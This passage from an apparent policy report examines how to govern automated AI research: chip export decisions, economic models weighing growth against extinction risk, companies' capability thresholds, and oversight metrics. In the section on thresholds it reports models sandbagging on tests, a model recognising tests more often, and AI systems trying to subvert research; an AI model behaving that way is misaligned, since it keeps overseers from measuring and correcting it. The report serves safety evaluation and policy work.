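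Separating promotion from regulation seems worthwhile because it stops the people who want a project to succeed from controlling the money for finding its problems. But the separation worked as well as it did because the new regulator had its own experts and could refuse a licence. No agency has that power over a company's automated AI research. Even if one did, somebody above both agencies would still have to decide how much speed to give up for how much safety.

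### AI chips for China

The US Commerce Department has a similar mix of tasks. It promotes American exports, and its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive exports to allow. The most contested of these are AI chips for China, which matter here because automated research needs a lot of computing power.

The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December President Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a 25% fee. He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

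The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026. Officials had presumed they would refuse such exports, but under the new rule they judge each application separately. Chips must stay under a performance limit and pass independent testing in the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that officials still presume they will refuse shipments from third countries.

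Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau and is responsible for restricting exports, had pressed its staff to speed up H200 approvals. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the government approved sales of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to congressional committee figures reported by Reuters in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

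The US approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Kessler told Congress in July that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China then let in a limited number under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

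If the fee applied to the full price, the government would have collected about $600 million in that quarter alone, more than the Senate draft would give Genesis for a year. A fee like this gives the government a direct financial interest in granting approval. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted nuclear power to succeed, but it did not collect 25% of the price of each reactor.

### Leadership as a security goal

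Officials respond that leadership in a technology is itself a form of security. On this view, promotion doesn't conflict with safety, because the greater danger is that a hostile country gets ahead. The Genesis order describes a "race for global technology dominance" and lists national security among the mission's purposes. Kessler defended the H200 sales with a version of this argument, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

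These two versions can lead to opposite decisions. If security depends on having more capable AI than China, each chip sold to China shrinks the American lead. If it depends on Chinese companies continuing to build on American technology, refusing to sell drives them to local suppliers. The second version looks weaker after 2026, because the Chinese government itself limited the imports, showing that it did not intend to become dependent on American technology. Defenders of the sales could answer that the earlier American restrictions taught it to be careful.

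The argument for staying ahead is strongest when the danger comes from someone else. A country that leads in cyber skills can find and patch its own flaws before an attacker finds them, and a lead in AI research makes it less likely to face a rival with weapons it can't match. A lead doesn't remove the danger that a country's own automated research will move too fast for people to supervise. It could help if the country used some of it to slow down and test its systems, and several proposals for pacing depend on that. But a government that justifies its programme by the need to stay ahead will find it hard to give up any of its lead, particularly when its rivals are using the same argument.

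## How can the benefits be weighed against the danger?

Besides leadership, another reason to want faster AI research is that, if it goes well, people could become much richer and live much longer. Slowing it down would give up some of these gains. Economists have tried to weigh them against the chance of a catastrophe by asking what an imaginary planner who cares equally about everyone would choose. The answer depends less on how fast AI makes the economy grow than on whether it lengthens people's lives and how much danger a year of waiting would remove.

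### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount each year for ever.

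The planner should keep the AI running as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk:

*δ* × *v* < *g*

Here *g* is the growth from a year of use, *δ* is the chance of extinction from that year, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. One year of 10% growth is therefore worth an extinction risk of up to 1.7%. The planner never uses the AI if the risk is 2% a year, but at 1% the planner uses it until *v* reaches 10.

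How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from another dollar, and when γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total extinction risk is 4%.

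Jones also built a version in which the planner faces the danger only once, when adopting the AI, and can instead reject the AI and keep ordinary growth of 2%. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

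Unlimited consumption adds surprisingly little in the lower two rows. When γ is 2, a year of life today is worth 6 in Jones's figures, and the maximum is 7 however rich people become. Moving everyone from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same improvement without the danger, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

### Longer lives

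In the last column of the table, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter, even when γ is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because each one is another full year at 6 or 7 on the scale. The planner is also weighing deaths against deaths, and counts a death from cancer the same as a death in an AI catastrophe.

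Caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk a planner accepts. If AI only makes people richer, a planner who hardly discounts the future accepts less risk, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves death rates, the same planner accepts a risk of more than 90%, which few people would agree to, because all later generations would live longer too. The planner accepts so much risk partly because Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people do see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk.

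These results suggest that a developer who wants to justify a large risk should base its case on medical benefits rather than GDP. It would also have to show that people couldn't get the same benefits from safer systems, such as the laboratory agents of the Genesis Mission.

### Would automated research bring such growth?

Jones chose 10% annual growth as a generous assumption about AI, and economists disagree about whether automated research could achieve it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe two feedback loops. Progress in one field speeds up research in others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, this happened within six years when AI fully automated software research and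 5% of the work in other sectors. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, conclude more cautiously that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one unless production is automated too.

Jones expects slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, hold back everything that depends on them. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper suggests that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, notes that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by then, and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than they assume.

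This dispute affects the decision about risk less than one might expect. Replacing 10% growth with unlimited consumption raised the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points when γ was 2. The order of the effects may matter more. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains but may make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at software can't transform the economy by itself, but it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

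### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Jones's planner can't wait for AI to become safer, but the planner in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) can, and introduces a new technology one sector at a time. The technology starts out as good as the old one and improves faster. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of having disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that chatbots harm learning. In each sector that cannot give up the technology, the yearly damage is between one and five times what the technology produces there.

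Every year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. With these numbers, the chance of one falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adds the others as confidence grows. Adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

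There are two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so the potential losses also grow faster. Second, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so starting a little late gives up only a small share of them. At the paper's discount rate of 4%, a year's delay loses about 1.4% of the technology's total value if it improves by 2.6% a year, but only 0.2% if it improves by 3.8%. An irreversible disaster would also put those later benefits at risk.

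The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the benefits, because society would then want to keep the technology even after a disaster. Faster adoption can also be better if rules can prevent the misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger whether or not they use the technology. If people could learn only by using it, the planner might do better to experiment in a few sectors than to wait.

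The model also assumes that the technology keeps improving while people hold off using it. That is reasonable when a hospital waits a year to adopt a chatbot, because the developer keeps working on it, but it is wrong for automated AI R&D, where the improvement comes from using the system. If a pause stops the improvement too, a year's delay reduces the total value by about 4% instead of 0.2%. The model is therefore a good argument for releasing finished systems gradually, but a much weaker one for pausing the research.

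In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start with the uses most harmful to society, because those can be the most profitable. A government in the model can improve the outcome by taxing use, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough. AI research may be one of the most dangerous uses, and AI companies began using their models for it early.

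In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This is a good argument when a firm can afford to pay for the harm, but it doesn't help with extinction or with a loss larger than the firm is worth.

### A year's delay in numbers

Jones's figures can also show when a year's delay is worthwhile. If γ is 2, a year of life counts as 6 today and 7 in a world of unlimited wealth. In a hypothetical case, the whole future counts as 50 years after discounting and ordinary mortality, starting the AI now carries a 5% risk of extinction, and a year of safety work would reduce that risk to 4%.

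If the planner starts now, the future is worth 50 × 7 = 350, and a 95% chance of getting it is worth 332.5. If the planner waits, everyone has one ordinary year, worth 6. The remaining 49 years are worth 343, and a 96% chance of getting them is worth 329.3. Waiting is therefore worth 335.3, which is 2.8 more than starting now, or nearly half a year of present-day life for each person. Waiting would still be better if the year's work lowered the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

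If the AI would also halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, the future would count as about 67 years, and a year of waiting would mean five more deaths per thousand people. Waiting still scores higher, at 445.0 against 443.3, but to be worth the delay, the safety work now has to lower the risk by at least 0.6 points.

So a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes a fairly small amount of danger, but not if it removes none, and we can't work out from these models how much it would remove. Houlden's extension of Jones's model (2024) lets the planner pause for safety work and allows for growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. An error in the code affected the results on pauses. After it was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that some pausing was best in certain cases.

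### Delay also costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could prevent most of the about 170,000 deaths that occur every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect another 1,400 years of life instead of 40. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

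That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom accounts for safety work, the best choice is often to wait, though usually for no more than a few years. He thinks the most valuable time to pause is just after the system is built, because researchers can then test the system itself. He would move quickly up to that point, and his planner sometimes speeds up the earlier research.

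Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because many people are young and unlikely to die for decades. A one-year delay would therefore mean less than a third as many deaths as the model implies. Bostrom also says that the best launch date could be considerably later if anti-aging treatments came from medical research or from more limited AI.

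He counts only the interests of people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström (2026) calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world not ending. The respondent accepted that people have such preferences, but defended the approach as one part of a more complicated ethical view.

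### The inputs are guesses

Jones says his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". With γ at 1, a 1% risk leads to 40 years of AI use and a 2% risk leads to none, so anyone who can choose the inputs can get almost any answer.

The answer depends just as much on less obvious assumptions, such as how good life is now. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner would accept an extinction risk of only 0.28% in exchange for 30% growth, with its equivalent of γ at 1.5. That limit is far stricter than Jones's for a γ of 2, mainly because Growiec and Prettner's model places a higher value on life today. Their results imply that life would lose all its value only if consumption fell to roughly a fifty-thousandth of today's level, so people already have nearly everything that consumption can give them. In Jones's model with γ at 2, life loses its value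 at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people in poor countries live on less than that and plainly value their lives.

One approach is to look for conclusions that hold across a wide range of guesses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, did this for spending on safety, which may lower the risk without delaying AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his main case, spending can eliminate at most half the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate only a quarter. The best choice is still to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million combinations of inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending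 did too little to reduce it.

Jones gives no weight to future generations in those figures. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to guard against catastrophes. Jones's exact percentages are not very reliable, since he had to guess the ranges too. But the case for spending more on safety is much stronger than the case for any particular figure for an acceptable risk.

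### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average can hide large disagreements about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so might accept more risk. In his first model, with γ at 2, a person with half the average consumption would accept a 4% extinction risk for a year of 10% growth, while a person with twice the average would accept about 0.8%. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have reason to want AI sooner, because they may not live to benefit from a later launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the launch date he considers best moves earlier.

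This argument assumes that the gains reach the people the risk is meant to help. Extinction would affect everyone, but the profits from automated research go first to the companies that own it, and nothing in these models guarantees that a poor country would share in the growth. Governments can also raise poor people's incomes by redistributing money, without endangering anyone's life. The case for speed is stronger for the old and the sick, because money can't buy a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

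### There is no single planner

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over when powerful AI arrives. A badly designed pause could also do more harm than good. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous jump in progress when it ended. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suspect they are unusually willing to take risks. In their model, lowering risk aversion (γ) from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable chance of extinction from 0.28% to 45%.

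The calculations can still help someone with only partial control decide whether to delay. In the first example, a year's work cuts the risk from 5% to 4%. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will start immediately anyway. If the rival's system is as safe as the developer's would be without the extra work, waiting is still better for society. Either the rival holds off and the safety work is worth the delay, or the rival goes ahead and people face the same danger and get the same benefits as if nobody had waited. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the rival's system carries a risk above about 5.8%. A developer who refuses to wait because someone else would go ahead therefore also needs to show that the other system would be more dangerous.

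## Where should a threshold be set, and what should it measure?

Unlike the planner in Jones's model, a developer writing a safety framework doesn't know how much danger each year of AI use adds, but still has to name the level of ability at which stronger safeguards will apply. A short calculation illustrates why reasonable people can name very different levels, though nobody has measured the quantities in it.

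### Where harm overtakes benefit

Suppose a number *c* describes how capable an AI is. Let its benefit be *b* × *c*^α and its expected harm *h* × *c*^β. The exponents set how steeply each one rises. If α is 1, doubling the capability doubles the benefit, and if β is 2, doubling the capability multiplies the harm by four. Benefit and harm are equal when *c*^(β − α) = *b*/*h*, which gives a crossing point *C*:

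*C* = (*b*/*h*)^(1/(β − α))

Harm exceeds benefit beyond *C* only if β is greater than α. If β is smaller, benefit exceeds harm beyond *C*, and if the exponents are equal, there is no crossing point. The table assumes that β is greater.

| β − α | *C* if *b*/*h* = 5 | *C* if *b*/*h* = 10 | *C* if *b*/*h* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 625 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

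If one expert thinks *b*/*h* is 5 and another thinks it is 20, their thresholds differ by a factor of four when harm rises much faster than benefit (top row), and by a factor of 256 when the two rise almost together (bottom row). If capability doubled every four months, the experts would disagree by eight months in the first case and by almost three years in the second. Small disagreements about the exponents matter too. With *b*/*h* at 10, the threshold is about 2,200 if the exponents differ by 0.3, and 100,000 if they differ by 0.2.

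Automated AI R&D probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because faster research brings both helpful and harmful capabilities sooner. Safeguards also have more effect there. Halving *h* doubles *C* in the top row but multiplies it by 16 in the bottom row. A developer that can show its safeguards halve the harm therefore has a good reason to move its threshold a long way, so outsiders have good reason to ask for proof.

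Even a planner who knew *C* exactly would want to stop before reaching it, because at *C* the harm cancels the whole benefit. With *b* at 10, *h* at 1, α at 1 and β at 2, benefit minus harm is greatest at a capability of 5, halfway to *C*.

### The thresholds that companies have set

In practice, companies set the threshold at an event they expect to recognise when it happens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers had set their thresholds ad hoc and given little justification for them. The table compares the thresholds for automated AI R&D in the frameworks of OpenAI (April 2025), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and Amazon (February 2025).

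| Threshold | Definition | What it measures | Declared crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Usefulness inside the company | Yes, by GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | Ability, or speed of progress | No |
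| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Developers have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Speed of progress | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | Ability | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
| Amazon | The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that would pose severe risks | Ability | Not by Nova Premier in 2025 |

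GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model meeting the High level that OpenAI released outside the company, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an issue of his AI newsletter, and credits OpenAI for admitting it. In its launch announcement, OpenAI explained that such models might accelerate progress "faster than safeguards or human oversight can adapt" (quoted by ptd, 2026, in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*).

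Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented its automated research intern as a goal achieved, yet that system is hard to distinguish from the assistant described in the definition of High capability. In addition to the strong security its policy requires at this level, OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but Mowshowitz doubts these steps would be enough if it mattered most. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic, meanwhile, was warning investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition.

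### Ability, use or speed

A developer can test what a model can do, track how much its researchers rely on the model, or measure whether AI progress speeds up. A model usually has an ability before researchers rely on it, and they rely on it before it changes the pace of research, so how early the developer is warned depends largely on which of these the threshold measures.

A developer can run ability tests before anyone uses the model for real work, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean faster research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as generating and choosing research ideas. A model could also score very well while a lack of chips still slows its team's research. A better score on a more general measure, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text),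 doesn't necessarily mean faster research either.

Tests can also miss a real danger if a model sandbags, meaning that it does worse on a test than it would in real use. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either work around this or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Following this guidance has become harder, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

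When dangerous models are rare, false alarms can cause more delay than correct ones. Suppose a company tests 20 models over several years, and two of them could transform AI research. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the others will give, on average, 1.8 correct alarms and 3.6 false ones. If each alarm delays a model by three months, the false ones add almost 11 months of delay in total. Raising the score that triggers an alarm would reduce that delay but let more dangerous models through.

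OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how much a real alarm disrupts development. In August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models that it intended to release, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and extended its monitoring. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. This alarm wasn't false, but a false one would have caused much of the same delay and used much of the same computing power for no benefit.

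Measuring use avoids the gap between test scores and real work. It is also more relevant to an unreleased model, which can change AI research without having any customers. However, the published figures, such as agent-workdays and lines of code, mostly count activity. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value for any of these figures that would trigger a limit.

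The speed of progress is the measure closest to the danger OpenAI describes, that its oversight will be too slow to find and reduce new risks. It also gives the latest warning, because a developer has to build several better models before it can tell that they are arriving faster. Even then, the estimate is imprecise: METR's interval for Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier speed, so if the threshold were a doubling, Anthropic could have crossed it or fallen well short.

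An early signal works best when it triggers a minor response, such as extra monitoring or an outside review. A halt needs better evidence because it is more disruptive, but a developer that waits for very good evidence will already have undergone some of the acceleration it was worried about.

### Would OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

Critics argued in 2026 that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect only after about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. Their calculation uses the part of the definition about speed, which requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If progress jumped to that speed overnight and "several months" means six, AI would advance as far before reaching the threshold as it would have in 6 × 5 = 30 months at the old pace.

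That is two and a half years' worth of progress, a little less than the critics say, made in the six calendar months between the jump and the alarm. If "several" means three months, the figure falls to 15 months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the improvement from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, and it says that a fivefold speedup would compress such a step into four weeks. Six months at that pace would bring six or seven such improvements, and three months about three.

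The critics acknowledge that assuming a sudden jump makes their figure too low. If the pace instead rose steadily over a year, from the 2024 level to five times as fast, it would average three times the 2024 level. AI would then make 36 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the six-month count began, and 66 months' worth by the time it ended. The complaint is therefore broadly right, but the figure can change by years depending on the assumed path to the fivefold rate.

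OpenAI could reply that it might judge the faster pace sustainable, as the definition requires, after a few weeks instead of waiting months. It could also reply that a superhuman research-scientist agent would trigger the halt regardless of the pace. But the framework names no test for such an agent, and many slightly weaker agents might greatly speed up research before any one of them outdid the best human scientists.

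The critics also suspect that measurement error could hide a fivefold acceleration. METR's results suggest that a speedup that large would probably have stood out, at least where outsiders have good access to a company's data, since even METR's highest estimate for Anthropic was below threefold. The bigger problem with the definition is that OpenAI hasn't said how it would measure a generation of progress, so two honest analysts could use different methods and disagree.

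The critics tentatively propose instead to halt when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months. They chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. This threshold is much more concrete, but it is still uncertain when a model would reach it. If the best model can now do 16-hour tasks, then two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours, is 4.4 doublings away. That would take about a year and a half if task length doubles every four months, and about two and a half years if it doubles every seven.

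A two-month threshold also needs a clear unit. Counting the two months around the clock, as 1,460 hours, rather than as working time would put the threshold two more doublings away. To know that a model had crossed it, testers would need a collection of two-month tasks and a reasonable idea of how long people take to do them.

### One threshold for every company

Outsiders have trouble comparing companies because the companies set different thresholds and often keep their testing methods private. A developer with a weak or vague threshold can move faster than one with a strict threshold while claiming to have made a similar promise. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. Auditors could check the common threshold now, but enforcing it would require a body with the power to inspect companies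 and impose consequences.

Expected harm would be the common measure for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, then compare the results with and without AI. If 1,000 attacks are attempted in a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $120 million, an increase of $100 million. A further factor accounts for who can use the model. If restricting it to vetted customers left a fifth of the added harm, AI would add $20 million instead of $100 million.

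The method still depends on guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the cyber inputs themselves as illustrations, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biology.

This method doesn't suit automated AI R&D, which has no attacks to count and could worsen many other dangers at once, including loss of control and the concentration of power. The factor for access would also be misleading, because it would make a model that no customer can use look almost harmless, even while its developer is using it to build the next one.

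The proposed threshold for automated AI R&D is therefore a substantial increase in the measured speed of AI progress. An assessor would choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and then check whether a new model breaks that trend. Anterola and colleagues say this covers the language Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use.

The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, using a baseline that starts around spring 2024, about when progress across the industry had already accelerated once. Compared with the industry's pace before then, the speedup might be closer to fourfold, although the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's definition refers to progress in 2024, which includes both the slower and the faster pace. Google DeepMind's definition refers only to historical rates.

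A fixed starting date is a better baseline than the previous year. If assessors compared each year only with the one before, the rate of progress could rise by half every year without ever doubling from one year to the next, even though it would be about five times as fast after four years.

Assessors would also have to agree whose progress counts. METR's two figures are 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all developers' models. Anthropic would have crossed a threshold set between them, but the industry as a whole would not. Assessors would then have to decide whether it matters if an acceleration comes from buying more chips instead of from automated research. The cause makes little difference if the worry is that people can't keep up. It matters much more when choosing a response, because limits on automated researchers won't help much if the extra speed comes from somewhere else.

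### Can people still follow the work?

A threshold could also measure oversight directly. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or by leaving fewer people who know the code well. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and other AI systems can help review them. If people can properly check 1,000 changes a week and agents submit 3,000, tools that double the reviewers' capacity would reduce the number of unchecked changes from 2,000 a week to 1,000.

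Chan and colleagues propose metrics for companies and governments to track. Some measure how far automation has gone, such as the number of human researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Others concern oversight, such as which high-stakes decisions a company leaves to AI, what its agents have permission to do, how its researchers spend their time, and how often an AI system tries to subvert the research. A company could also examine how past errors got through its checks, though Chan and colleagues expect this to take the most effort.

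They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. This comparison matters for OpenAI's hope that automated research will help solve alignment. If safety teams became twice as productive and capability teams four times as productive, safety work would be falling behind even though both teams could report success.

No single metric is very reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. If a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but they can't see most of what matters for oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals.

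Bodkin and colleagues object that these metrics don't show when automation has gone too far. They propose comprehension audits, which are similar to the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a new training method, and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team must understand the design and the code thoroughly and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain exactly why the resulting model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field knows.

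If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until it can pass. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authorisation to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was rising while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

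An audit of this kind has a clear result and doesn't depend on a forecast. It also lets a company move as fast as its staff can understand the work, which preserves more of the benefit than a fixed speed limit would. But a team could explain every part of a new training method and still produce a model with dangerous abilities, so audits could supplement a capability threshold but not replace it.

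### Can a concrete red line track the danger?

Many researchers who worry about automated AI R&D doubt that anyone can draw a useful line around it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Semafor's account of what appears to be the same survey gives the number as 20, so the count seems to depend on the question. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear.

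The two-month rule could force a company to halt for little reason if its model could do two-month tasks but a shortage of chips kept research at its usual pace. The rule would never apply if thousands of agents sped up research enormously by doing tasks of a few days each. A company might also train its models to stay just below the threshold on the official test. A vaguer threshold, such as "recursive self-improvement", tracks the danger more closely but leaves the company to decide when it has been reached.

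The doubt is a stronger objection to letting one number decide whether a company must stop than to using a number to decide when outsiders should take a closer look. They could then consider the model's abilities, its use inside the company, the speed of progress and the state of oversight together. Outside organisations tested the biological and cyber skills of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but none assessed self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such an assessment is possible, but it took eleven weeks. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, about a year's worth of progress could happen in that time.

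## What happened to Anthropic's threshold as its models came near it?

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI R&D to its safety policy in October 2024 and has changed the definition four times since. Three of the changes came in 2026, when its models were getting close to the threshold. In November 2026 it announced that it had met the latest version. Anthropic may have moved the threshold because it valued the capability, or it may have corrected earlier wordings that measured the wrong thing.

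### Five wordings in two years

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used a different trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in 2024 that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't call for stronger safeguards. It kept the ability as a checkpoint for further testing. It also added a threshold for AI research, because AI-driven progress might outpace its efforts to find and address new risks.

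| Version | Key words | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | "significantly advance AI development" | AI contributes a great deal to building better AI |
| 2.1, March 2025 | "fully automate entry-level AI research work"; "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Lower level: a model can do a junior researcher's job. Upper level: it makes progress much faster |
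| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | A model can double the pace of 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress"; "could lead to even greater acceleration" | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or automation doubles the pace expected without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "the fastest rate of extended progress"; "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without AI's help |

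"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice the computing power and a method twice as efficient counts as a fourfold scaleup.

Versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 changed other parts of the policy. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

### The end of the entry-level test

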